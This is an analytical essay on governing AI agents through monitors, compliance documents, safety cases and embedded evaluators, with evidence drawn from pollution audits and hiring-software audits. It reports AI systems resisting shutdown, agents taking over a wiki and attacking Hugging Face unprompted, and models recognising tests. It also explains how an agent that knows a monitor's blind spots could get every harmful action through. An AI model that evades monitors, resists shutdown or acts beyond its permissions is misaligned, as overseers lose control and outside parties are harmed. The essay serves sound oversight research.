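Sorting mistakes also do more harm when the supervised system is looking for them. At auto mode's launch recall of 83%, a monitor would miss about 4 of the 24 harmful types. About one in six harmful actions would get through if an agent stumbled into them at random, but all of them would if the agent wanted to do harm and knew which four types the monitor missed. Average recall is therefore a poor guide to how well a monitor would stop such an agent. This is the strongest part of Aguirre's case, since he treats control as a contest with a faster and more strategic opponent.

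The right-hand column can also be wrong. Yampolskiy discusses a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop, which is safe in a car park but may kill somebody in the fast lane of a motorway. A stop command that arrives after a deletion has finished doesn't bring the files back. Aguirre reports that AI systems already show some resistance to shutdown, so pressing the button might not stop the agent. The button is a simple and powerful regulator only where stopping is safe and the agent can't interfere with it. Both conditions have to be established separately for each deployment and can't be proved by a theorem.

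Long tasks create a further difficulty. *Special Operations Forces* (2016) points out that the theory of control usually assumes a single well-defined scale of behaviour, but a controller in a complex environment must match disturbances at several scales. An agent with 1,024 types of action has more than a million possible sequences of two actions, and its sequences of ten actions have 100 bits of variety. One press of the button still stops any of them, but a list of 24 bad actions is no longer enough. This problem led OpenAI to monitor whole trajectories.

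### What to do when the regulator is too small

Ashby's *An Introduction to Cybernetics* considers what to do when a system is too large for its regulator. The regulator can accept a less exact result, increase its own capacity, or find some constraint in the disturbances that makes them less varied than they first appeared. Each option has a counterpart in AI oversight.

A regulator needs less capacity when more outcomes count as acceptable. If four outcomes are acceptable instead of one, it needs two bits less. The owner of a coding agent might tolerate failed tests, clumsy code and wasted hours, and insist only that the agent never leaks customer data or destroys work that nobody can recover. Yampolskiy objects that partial safety is not enough when human existence is at stake. He is right about that outcome, but his objection is a reason to be strict about catastrophes and lenient about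 everything else, because an overseer who tries to prevent every small error will have less capacity left for the large ones.

Traffic lights illustrate constraint. Three lamps that can each be on or off could make eight patterns, but British traffic lights normally show only four. A driver who knows this has 2 bits to deal with instead of 3. Overseers of AI agents can impose constraints as well as discover them. Suppose the 1,024 types of action come from ten independent yes-or-no features, such as whether an action uses the network or deletes anything. If an administrator sets permissions that fix four of these features, the monitor has only 64 types, or 6 bits, to deal with.

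Constraints imposed on an agent are generally safer than those discovered in its behavior. An agent that has never used the network may start doing so, especially after a model update, whereas an agent with no network access can't, as long as the restriction works. But restrictions involve what Chin and colleagues describe as a trade-off between variety and alignment. If a delivery company dictates every turn, its drivers will be obedient but unable to cope with a closed road. Knowledge workers often need freedom to find the best solution, so a manager who restricts them too tightly may lose the result the restrictions were meant to secure. Similarly, an agent with very narrow permissions is easy to regulate partly because it can't do much.

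Stafford Beer, a British management theorist, applied Ashby's law to organisations. He thought of management as reducing the variety that reaches the manager and amplifying the variety of the manager's own actions. A monthly summary reduces variety by turning thousands of transactions into a page that one person can read. A standing instruction amplifies it, since one sentence can govern what a hundred employees do in situations the manager never sees. But the summary may leave out the transaction that mattered most, and the employees may misunderstand the instruction.

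An AI monitor both reduces thousands of actions to a few dozen flags for someone to review and amplifies a short written policy into thousands of separate judgments. This makes it an attractive way to enlarge a regulator, but it carries both of Beer's risks.

### AI monitors as part of the regulator

Ashby regarded building a machine with desired properties as an act of regulation, because the builder has to select that machine from many possible ones. The law therefore applies to the builder as well as the machine. He also observed that several selectors can share one act of selection. If software cuts 1,024 job applicants to 32 and a manager then picks one, each contributes 5 of the 10 bits of selection required.

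This is a helpful way to think about AI monitors because it avoids the question of whether humans or the AI are in control. People can contribute a small part of the selection and still get the result they want. Chin and colleagues compare this to a shepherd who controls a flock with the help of a dog. The shepherd doesn't direct each sheep, and couldn't, but the flock still ends up where the shepherd wants it.

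The amplification can be roughly a thousandfold. In the example with 24 harmful types, the builder supplies a list of 161 bits, and the stop-or-go decisions over a million actions come to about 160,000 bits. As with Ashby's thermostat, the rest of the information comes from observation, in this case of the agent.

Unlike a thermostat's builder, who knows why it switches on, the builder of an AI monitor usually doesn't know why it reaches a particular verdict. Auto mode's default rules are far too short to settle every case, so the model fills the gaps with what it learned from enormous amounts of text. In Ashby's terms, training has supplied most of the selection, and no person chose or checked most of it. The monitor may easily have enough variety to satisfy the law but use that variety badly.

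Even so, AI monitors handle the slow executive's problem fairly well. A monitor that runs as fast as the agent can check each action before it takes effect. A company can also run more copies of the monitor as it adds agents, which it can't do with experienced human reviewers. Yampolskiy's point about slow human reactions therefore doesn't apply to AI monitors, though his point about emergent behaviour still does.

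This assumes that the monitor adds to the work people already do. If a company installs a monitor and lays off its human reviewers, or keeps them but lets their skills decay, it may end up with a different regulator of about the same size. The new regulator would be faster but probably worse at recognising unfamiliar problems.

### Whether checking is easier than doing

Supporters of AI monitoring often rely on the idea that checking work is easier than doing it. If that is true, a monitor could supervise an agent more capable than itself, and people could supervise the monitor.

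This is certainly true in some cases. Finding the prime factors of 8,051 by trying the primes in order takes 23 divisions, while checking the answer, 83 × 97, takes one multiplication. The gap grows enormously with larger numbers, at least for known methods on ordinary computers. Computer scientists widely believe that many other problems are like this, though nobody has proved it in general.

Monitors often have to determine whether a program is free of flaws, which is much harder than checking a claim that it contains a particular one. A particular flaw is usually easy to confirm because somebody can point to the faulty line and show what it does, but no single line can show that a program has no flaws. An agent that wanted to hide something would need only one good hiding place, and the monitor would have to look in all of them. Checking is therefore easier when the agent has to prove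 that its work is good than when the monitor has to prove that nothing is wrong with it.

Yampolskiy cites a result by van Leeuwen and Wiedermann showing that an observer cannot always tell, by inspecting and monitoring a robot's program, whether the robot will always obey a given set of rules. A monitor can still approve the programs it can verify and block all the others, including those it can't work out. The result means that such a monitor will sometimes block a harmless program, which is a drawback but not a catastrophe. Developers can make this less of a problem by requiring agents to write code in a form that is easy to verify.

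Many judgments also depend on facts outside the work. A monitor could interpret a deletion command perfectly and still lack information about what the user wanted. Asking the user would help much more than making the monitor more capable. It seems that checking is easier than doing for some tasks and that developers can arrange work to make this true of more tasks. But this isn't a general law that guarantees AI oversight will succeed, and researchers need to test how far it holds in experiments with monitors weaker than the systems they check.

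### Who checks the monitor

People who need an AI monitor because they can't check an agent may not be able to check the monitor either. A second monitor could check the first, but it would need checking too. Yampolskiy quotes the economist Joshua Gans, who argues that an AI would face its own control problem if it switched on a more powerful AI. He also remarks that multiple AIs are harder to make safe than one.

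Gans argues that a control problem arises only if the new system has different interests from whoever activates it, wants more resources than equally strong or weaker agents hold, and has more power than whoever activates it. A monitor that can only pass or block an action needn't be very powerful, even if it is very good at reading code. This is a strong reason to give monitors narrow permissions.

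Simple counting supports the same advice. If an agent has 1,024 possible actions and its monitor has 1,024 possible responses, there are more than a million combinations, any of which might produce a surprise. If the monitor can only pass or block, there are 2,048. Chin and colleagues also warn that interventions meant to secure control can become new disturbances. They imagine an AI system that watches a tense border and makes too many errors. The government replaces it with a large military force while engineers repair it, and the neighbouring country takes this for preparation for war. Connecting fast systems can also create trouble that none would have caused alone. Chin and colleagues mention the stock market's Flash Crash of 2010, in which ordinary trading algorithms got into a rapid feedback loop.

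However, narrow permissions don't remove the trade-off between variety and alignment. A monitor that only applies a short list of rules is easy to trust, but it will miss a violation the list doesn't mention. A monitor with more discretion might catch that violation, but it would also have more room to apply standards its designers never intended, and someone would have to notice if it did.

Adding layers of monitors would help if their mistakes were independent. If each of three monitors missed 17% of violations, two together would miss about 3% and all three about 0.5%. If they all missed the same violations, three would be no better than one. Whether the regress is harmless or serious therefore depends on how similar the monitors are, which researchers can measure.

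The checking also doesn't have to go on forever. People can test a monitor without repeating all its work, just as the owner of a water bath can check its thermostat with a separate thermometer. But reading a random sample of the actions the monitor passed is not a very good test when violations are rare. Suppose there are 10 violations in 10,000 actions and the monitor misses two. A person who read 500 of the passed actions, chosen at random, would have only about a 10% chance of finding either violation.

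Planting violations works much better. If testers hide 100 known violations among the agent's actions and the monitor catches 83, they have a reasonable estimate of its recall after very little reading. *Requisite Variety, Autopoiesis, and Self-organization* mentions that a controller should add variety when its environment has too little. Planted violations do this for a monitor that would otherwise rarely see a violation. They can't show how the monitor would handle a kind of violation the testers never thought of, which a more capable agent is more likely to come up with.

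## What paper-based compliance can and cannot detect

Governments, like companies that run AI agents, can't read everything the agents do, so they mostly ask for documents. This is called paper-based compliance, though almost all the documents are now electronic. A developer writes down its safety policy, assesses the risks of its models, keeps logs and reports serious incidents. An authority or an auditor later reads some of this material.

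Paper-based compliance forms a control loop with the same parts as a thermostat. The reports are the sensor, an official compares them with the law, and the intervention is a fine or an order to withdraw a product. How well the loop works depends on what the reports contain, how often they arrive and what the authority can do in response.

### What the law requires

The most detailed requirements in the European Union's AI Act apply to high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or forms part of a medical device. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically. Under Article 26, organisations that use them must monitor how they work, keep the logs for at least six months and suspend use if they find a serious risk. Under Article 72, the supplier must keep collecting and analysing performance data after the sale. Article 14 goes furthest beyond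 paperwork, because it requires that the people who oversee a system be able to understand, override and stop it.

None of these duties applies yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and, for AI built into regulated products, 2 August 2028. Some sources, including *The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026), give the original date of August 2026. Even once the duties apply, they would usually not cover an ordinary coding agent, because whether a system counts as high-risk depends mainly on what people use it for.

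The models behind coding agents fall under separate rules for general-purpose AI. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026) compares this threshold with those in American laws. Developers of the most capable models must test them, including by attacking them, and must reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these rules. It can demand documents, conduct its own evaluation of a model with access to the model or its source code, ask a company to restrict or withdraw the model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

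The power to run evaluations gives the Commission its own way to check AI systems directly, which most authorities lack. But the Act reserves these evaluations for cases where the documents are insufficient or there may be a serious risk across the EU, so they are more like investigations than continuous monitoring.

Developers can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. Signatories write a safety framework, send the Commission a report on each of their most capable models and, in many cases, let independent evaluators test the model.

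American states rely more heavily on documents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and a report on each new model, and must normally send the state a quarterly summary of the risks from using their models internally. The law does not require any outside testing. New York's RAISE Act is similar and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026). Lawfare reports that the act has the same revenue threshold.

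The Decoder article *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes Illinois' SB 315 as another transparency bill of this kind. Anthropic backed all three, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, now thinks transparency is not enough. He wants mandatory tests by qualified outsiders and a government agency that can block dangerous models, much as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground unsafe aircraft.

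### Whether a log can answer a legal question

Even a complete and honest log may not answer the question an investigator has to settle. Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, a technical report by a single author, proposes a criterion for when it can. Janssen considers yes-or-no questions about particular events, such as whether protected data left a company's systems, and excludes broad properties such as fairness. A record answers a question if some procedure, applied to the record alone, always gives the right answer. He argues that the record must then contain two things:

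1. The legal category of each relevant event, for instance that a certain file held protected data.
2. The relation between events on which the answer depends, for instance that a message drew on that file.

His main example is a company with two AI agents. Agent A can read a deal room, where the company keeps confidential information that could move share prices. Agent B can message the company's traders. A barrier is supposed to keep the deal room's information from reaching the traders, but each agent has permission for everything it does.

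Suppose the log shows that A opened a file at 10:00 and B sent the traders a message at 10:05. A may have copied a figure from the file into some notes that B then used, or B may have been summarising a newspaper article. The barrier failed in the first case and held in the second, but the log is the same in both. Any procedure that uses only the log must therefore produce the same result in both cases and be wrong in one of them.

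Making the log tamper-proof doesn't help. It would prove that nobody had altered the entries, which were accurate in the first place.

To settle the question, the company has to label the deal room as a confidential source and the trading desk as a forbidden destination, and track which text draws on which source. Without the labels, the record wouldn't show that any of the text was confidential, and without the tracking, it wouldn't connect a confidential file to a message sent to traders.

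Tracking is difficult with language models because they paraphrase and combine what they read. Janssen acknowledges that his approach misses information that passes through a model's internal state, or through a summary whose sources are no longer recorded. A cautious company could treat everything A writes after opening the file as confidential. If none of that text reached B, and the company had tracked every channel between the two agents, the barrier held. If some did, the record would show only that a leak was possible.

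A stricter question is also whether B's message would have been the same if the deal room had contained something else. Computer scientists call this property noninterference, and checking it requires comparing at least two runs. An auditor who has only the log of a single run can't make that comparison, but a tester with access to both agents can change the files and run the agents again, many times if necessary, since language models' outputs vary from run to run.

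Janssen also applies the criterion to human oversight. A log may show that an agent carried out a payment without showing whether anyone had both the authority and the time to stop it. Article 12 requires a log but does not, on its face, require this information. A company could therefore satisfy Article 12 and still be unable to show that the oversight Article 14 demands was possible.

The criterion is close to a truism, since no one can settle a question from a record that omits the deciding fact. Janssen allows that the criterion would be trivial if companies' records already contained the labels and relations. His basic log records only what happened, when, and whether the agent had permission. A full transcript might let an investigator recognise the leaked figure, and investigators can also interview people. Meeting the criterion wouldn't guarantee much either, because a company could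 label its events falsely.

The criterion is still a useful checklist, and it may prove to be more. Janssen has designed an experiment in which three panels of experts answer the same questions. The first gets the basic log, the second also gets a record of what drew on what, and the third gets both plus the legal labels. If the first panel did as well as the third, he would consider the criterion false or trivial. He has reported no results, so nobody yet knows how often real logs fail in this way.

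### What documents do well

Documents can cover things that no monitor of an agent could observe. A monitor that reads commands can't detect whether the company rushed the agent's training, or whether the company's safety staff have the power to delay a release. Rules addressed to the company can cover both. They also stay in force when the company replaces a model, whereas a test of the old model may reveal little about the new one.

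Documents also establish who is responsible. *Who Will Monitor the AI Monitors?* (Howell, 2024) criticises the EU's rules and the American federal rules of the time as bureaucratic, but notes that both required named people to be accountable for an AI system. This matters more as agents do more of the work, since a company can't fine or dismiss an agent.

Writing a plan forces a company to prepare. If the plan must name the person who can pause a training run, managers have to choose somebody before an emergency. Many plans go unread, but choosing the person during the emergency would be worse.

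Documents also make some kinds of lying punishable. SB 53 forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and the Commission can fine a company that gives it misleading information. A specific written claim is much easier to punish than a vague assurance. The threat of punishment deters a company only if somebody might discover the lie, so it works best alongside other sources of evidence, such as whistleblowers, whom SB 53 also protects.

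A published document also gives outsiders something to check. When METR reviewed a pilot risk report by Anthropic, the company shared some unredacted internal material, answered written questions and let METR interview key employees. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz harshly criticizes much of the industry in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, but he values these risk reports and has often found things in them that were alarming, or embarrassing for the company.

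### Where documents fail

The most obvious weakness is that the company writes the reports. Mowshowitz doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that a determined company couldn't game. He points out that Anthropic wrote one framework to satisfy SB 53 and keeps another, its Responsible Scaling Policy, for its own use. Similarly, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the Californian and European requirements, while its older Preparedness Framework includes practices that "go beyond current legal requirements" (OpenAI, 2026).

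A company may sensibly promise the state less than it hopes to do, so having two documents is not necessarily deceptive. But SB 53 penalises a developer for breaking the framework it publishes under the law, so the state will find it harder to enforce a promise that appears only in the other document.

Companies also decide, at least at first, what counts as an incident. The Standard's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* (2026) relays a Reuters report that OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki site, and that company officials knew and chose not to disclose it. OpenAI replied that this was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. The company acknowledged some other incidents only after outsiders made them public.

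OpenAI's explanation may well be consistent with the law. SB 53 requires developers to report losing control of a model only if this causes death or injury, though they must also report a model that deceives them in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. A harmless takeover of an abandoned website could easily fall outside both categories, even though it is the sort of early warning an authority would want.

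In September 2026, OpenAI began publishing regular reports on misaligned behaviour, starting with six cases. The company warned that these were not a complete account and did not show how often such behaviour happens, so outsiders can't estimate what share of incidents it reports.

Howell raises a different objection, that written risk assessments assume developers already know the risks. She counts 767 uses of the word "risk" in the EU's text and almost no discussion of uncertainty, meaning dangers that nobody can yet measure. Word counts are weak evidence, and incident reports can describe surprises that a risk assessment missed. But Howell is right that a company can't assess a danger it hasn't thought of. Telukunta and colleagues argue that this problem is worse for agents than for conventional software. Conventional software follows steps that its programmers laid out, so certifying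 the program mostly certifies what it will do, but an agent chooses its steps while it runs.

The rules also focus mostly on models that companies release. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers internal use only in some cases where a model might get around oversight. But models can do harm before release. In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, although nobody had asked them to.

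Finally, documents are slow compared with the monitoring OpenAI set up after that attack. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes classifiers that check a model's activations at every token (roughly, every word) and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. The company aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of a concern coming up. If the alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers.

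| Rule | Time allowed for a report or alert | What can follow |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | correction, withdrawal, fines |
| EU code of practice, general-purpose models | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | evaluation by the Commission, restriction or withdrawal, fines |
| California, SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | penalty of up to $1 million per violation |
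| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours | penalty of up to $1 million, or $3 million for later violations |
| OpenAI's internal target | 30 minutes, then 30 more to rule out a false alarm | a pause |

The comparison is a little unfair, because a report to an authority requires more care than an alert to a colleague. But an agent could start and finish an attack well within any of the legal deadlines. In every row, timing starts only when a person or system notices a problem.

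Slow inspection is less of a problem when the thing inspected changes slowly, as with a lift, whose cables wear gradually enough for a yearly check. But a developer can change how a model behaves with a single update, and an agent can meet a new situation at any moment. Janssen argues from Ashby's law that an audit at a single point in time can't regulate such agents if it is the only oversight. He calls this an application of the law rather than a proof. That seems right, because an auditor can affect many future actions at once by getting a company to remove an agent's network access.

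A $1 million fine under SB 53 is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company subject to the law's main duties, and a far smaller share for the leading developers. The Commission's 3% fine is harder to ignore. Neither fine stops a model that is already misbehaving, so the authority has to rely on the company to stop it.

### Safety cases before training

One way to improve a document is to require it before something important can proceed. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Industries where failures can kill people have long used safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that AI developers use them to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

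A safety case has to connect its evidence to its conclusion, whereas a risk assessment can just list dangers with a reassurance under each. Suppose a developer claims that a training run can't harm anyone outside the company. It might argue that the model runs in a sandbox (an isolated computing environment), that a monitor would catch any escape, and that somebody would then stop the run in time. The developer needs evidence that each of these claims is true and that together they support its conclusion.

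If the sandbox fails in one run in 100 and the monitor missed 17% of violations in tests, the chance of an undetected escape is 0.17% per run, assuming the two failures are independent. If the model escapes only when it has also found something the monitor misses, the chance is 1%, about six times higher. In a good safety case, the developer has to defend the assumption of independence, and a reviewer can then challenge it.

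In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward. OpenAI hopes these documents will eventually be full safety cases, but it doubts that arguments about AI can soon be as rigorous as those about aircraft or nuclear power, because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

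Most of OpenAI's guidelines concern live safeguards. The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists a monitor with high recall, alerts that reach a person on call, automatic pauses and tamper-proof transcripts of what agents did. OpenAI also wants developers to track whether models recognise that they are being tested, and to set levels of this awareness that would block further training. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of finished models.

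OpenAI has since gone further. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), the company has introduced safety cases and requires models to pass a safety review before they move from research to internal use, and again before release. It now trains frontier models without live internet access.

Reviewing a safety case before the next stage of training is a clear improvement on a yearly report, because the review comes before the danger and not starting the stage is a simple and powerful intervention. But OpenAI writes the case, judges it and bears the cost of any delay. Its Safety Advisory Group may review the decisions and a committee of its foundation's board may oversee them, but neither is an outside authority. A careful safety case can also be wrong, especially about a model that behaves differently once training continues. The live monitor is there partly for that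 reason, so the argument for safety depends on how good the monitor is.

### Evaluators inside the company

Another way to improve on self-reporting is to place independent evaluators inside AI companies. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes that every frontier developer give a team of them continuing access much like an employee's. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess its training methods and finished models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that authorities sometimes place inside banks. He committed Anthropic to the idea without waiting for competitors, and Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same.

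CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported on 15 October that six METR employees had desks, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. The METR employees can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require redactions in narrow categories. METR can object publicly to a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted content.

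SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest of three tiers of evaluators. Evaluators in that tier investigate a narrow subject and need Anthropic's approval to publish.

The evaluators may not be fully independent, since Anthropic chooses them. CNA notes an earlier report that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought considerable control over what outside reviewers could publish. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* says that Anthropic requires evaluators to hold no stake in the company and not to depend on it financially or operationally. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, but it accepts access to models and free use of them. Because its work requires this access, METR has some reason to stay on good terms with the companies that grant it. The right to complain publicly about redactions is a good safeguard against this, provided METR is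 willing to use it.

Jacob Krell, of the security company Suzu Labs, says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He points out that large banks have teams of resident examiners and decades of established procedure, and he expects the six to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents.

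Krell is right if auditing means reading everything, but evaluators don't have to watch the agents themselves. They could plant known violations to measure the recall of the company's monitor, or compare the company's internal alerts with the incidents it reported. Six people could do a good deal of this, but both checks require access that a reader of published reports doesn't have. Having the evaluators write a better summary of the company's paperwork would be a poor use of that access.

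Embedded evaluators still can't intervene. A bank's examiners work for an authority that can order the bank to change its behaviour, whereas METR can only report and publish. Anthropic concedes that the comparison with banking is imperfect. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) asks for legislation that would include embedded evaluators, risk assessments, testing and auditing, and limits on how fast AI may improve itself. Until such legislation passes, a company that invited evaluators in can presumably ask them to leave.

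### Compliance work done by AI

Perhaps AI systems should do compliance paperwork if it is otherwise too slow to keep up with AI. Cullen O'Keefe and Kevin Frazier, who say they are generally on opposite sides of the debate about regulating AI, agree that much compliance work could be automated. They expect future AI systems to test other models, watch for incidents, write transparency reports, track changes in the law and communicate with regulators.

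The main attraction of automated compliance is its low cost. O'Keefe and Frazier cite an estimate that the average American firm spends 1.34% of its labour costs on tasks related to regulation. Small companies would benefit most from cheaper compliance, because a fixed task is a heavier burden for them than for large ones. According to Lawfare, startups doubt that the revenue limits in state laws really spare them.

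O'Keefe and Frazier suggest that laws include an automatability trigger, which delays a rule until software can do most of the work of complying with it. Their example is a bill that restricts the export of AI models that would greatly help an untrained person engineer a pathogen. It would take effect a month after the US Secretary of Commerce found that an automated test could identify such models for at most $10,000 each, with false-positive and false-negative rates of no more than 1%. They give these figures only as illustrations.

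A low miss rate would be hard to prove. To be 95% confident that the test misses fewer than 1% of dangerous models, testers would need to run it on about 300 models already known to be dangerous, and it would have to catch every one. That many dangerous models are unlikely to exist. A strict trigger might therefore never go off, and O'Keefe and Frazier accept that even a workable one could go off too late if dangerous capabilities arrived before the software to test for them.

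They also propose lighter treatment for companies that use approved compliance software properly. Such a company might face fewer inspections, or a court might presume it had complied unless someone showed otherwise. A company that fed the software misleading information would lose this protection. The rule is sensible, but the authority would first have to discover the deception, which would be harder if it inspected the company less often.

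Automation can't do everything. O'Keefe and Frazier mention tests that require human participants, physical security at data centres, and mandatory waiting periods, which automation can't shorten.

If AI wrote the reports, a company could update its risk assessment after every training run instead of once a year, and an authority's own AI could read the result within minutes. Faster reporting wouldn't make the company more honest or give the authority any new power to act. If the company and the authority used similar models, both might also overlook the same problems.

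More frequent reports also don't help if they leave out the relevant information. Janssen predicts that extra logging helps less and less unless it adds the missing categories and relations. Even if an AI system sent the two agents' log to the authority every minute, nobody could tell from it whether the deal room's secrets had reached the traders. AI could help much more by adding the missing information as events happen, for instance by recognising that a file is confidential and that a message paraphrases it. The AI would then be acting as a monitor, and the record would be only as reliable as its judgments.

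## Field studies of audits, disclosure rules and voluntary commitments

Most AI laws are too new for anyone to have measured their effects. But economists have measured compliance with older kinds of rules, and some of the best evidence comes from factories in western India. The same auditors gave the regulator accurate or misleading reports depending on who hired them and whether anyone checked their work.

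### The pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required many of its dirtier plants to have a yearly environmental audit. An auditor visits three times, measures pollutants in the waste water and chimney gases, and reports to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. Under the original rules, each plant chose and paid its auditor. As safeguards, an audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row, and a firm caught filing false reports could lose its certification. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper one would cost around 40,000 at a textile factory, the most common kind of plant in the study area. Some auditors were evidently skipping measurements. The Board didn't trust the reports and reviewed them mostly as a formality.

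Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year trial that they ran with the Board. It covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half, chosen at random, moved to a new system with four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
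3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit.
4. In the second year, accuracy affected pay. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The engineers also repeated readings at a sample of plants that had stayed in the old system. The auditors had reported that 93% of these plants met the limit for particulates, the soot and dust from a boiler's chimney, but the engineers found that 59% exceeded it. The auditors' false figures clustered just below the limit, where they were unlikely to attract attention.

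| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Particulate readings just under the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings just under the limit, according to engineers | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants that auditors falsely put within the limit | about 29% | about 5% |

The new system therefore removed about four-fifths of the false reports. Many audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firms reported more pollution under the new rules, so the improvement didn't come from attracting more honest auditors.

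About six months after the last audit visit, plants under the new system were also polluting less than the comparison group, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from the economists' own research centre, puts the reduction at 28%. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction, because a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of it. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1% of readings, the estimate fell by nearly half.

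Almost all the improvement came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit barely rose, and the small increase could be due to chance. This is probably because the Board seldom imposed serious penalties for small violations. It threatened closure or cut off electricity in fewer than one in ten cases where its inspectors found a plant slightly over the limit, compared with over 70% of cases where a plant was at more than ten times the limit. Better reports changed behaviour mainly where a serious penalty was likely, which is good field evidence that the effect of monitoring depends on the enforcement that follows it.

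Duflo and colleagues can't say how much each of the four changes contributed, because every plant in the new system got all of them. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own. But the changes probably depend on one another. For example, if plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still win business, even with repeat measurements. The trial also lasted only two years, and the engineers might eventually have started colluding with the auditors. Gujarat adopted random assignment across the state in 2015 on the strength of the results. According to J-PAL, software now picks the auditor, so neither auditors nor officials can influence who audits whom.

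### What an AI monitor has in common with a pollution auditor

A company that monitors its own AI agents, much like a Gujarat plant under the old system, chooses and pays for its monitor. It can also adjust the monitor, and has a reason to make it lenient because every false alarm delays work. A language model has no clients to keep, so it won't soften a report for that reason, but a firm that sells monitors might tune them to please its customers. Monitors can become lenient without anyone being corrupt, because engineers who hear about every false alarm but never about missed violations will tend to loosen the settings.

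The evaluators inside Anthropic are a partial improvement because METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, but Anthropic still chose METR. Assigning evaluators at random would be difficult because so few are qualified, but an authority could at least choose them instead of the company.

Repeat measurement is probably the most useful part of the trial to copy, and it is also where factories and AI agents differ most. An engineer can remeasure the same chimney with the same instrument and get a number that everyone accepts, but no instrument measures whether an agent had permission to delete a branch. Pollution is also common enough for a small random sample to catch, while an agent's violations are usually too rare. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal that suits AI agents better, in which the inspector's employer secretly changes something and checks whether the inspector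 reports it. They didn't need to do this in Gujarat because pollution varies by itself. The equivalent for AI monitors is to plant known violations.

### New York's law on hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144 is much more relevant to AI than the Gujarat scheme, but its requirements are much weaker. Since July 2023, it has required employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to commission an independent bias audit every year, post the results and tell applicants about the tool. The audit compares how often the software favours people of different races and sexes. If the software advances 50% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants, the women's ratio is 35/50, or 0.7. In the US, a ratio under 0.8 is generally treated as a warning sign of discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can post a ratio of 0.7 and comply, though other discrimination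 laws still apply.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers for audit reports and notices a few months after the law took effect. They found 18 audit reports (about 5% of employers) and 13 notices (about 3%).

The study leaves open whether the 95% of employers without a posted report were breaking the law. An employer may use no such software, may be waiting for an auditor, or may have sent its notices by email. It may also have decided that the law doesn't apply to it, which is easy to do because the law covers software only if its output is the sole factor in a decision, outweighs every other factor or overrides a person's conclusion. Two employers can use identical software and have different duties, depending on how much weight they say they give it. Because of this uncertainty, which the study calls "null compliance", outsiders can count only the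 employers that comply.

The posted reports are hard to interpret for the same reason. Nearly all gave ratios above 0.8, perhaps because the software was fair, or perhaps because employers with bad results didn't post them. Those employers have a strong reason not to, since an applicant could use a bad result in a lawsuit. *Null Compliance* calculates the largest possible penalty for breaking Local Law 144 as $547,500 a year, and a discrimination case can cost much more, so a rational employer might risk a fine rather than publish.

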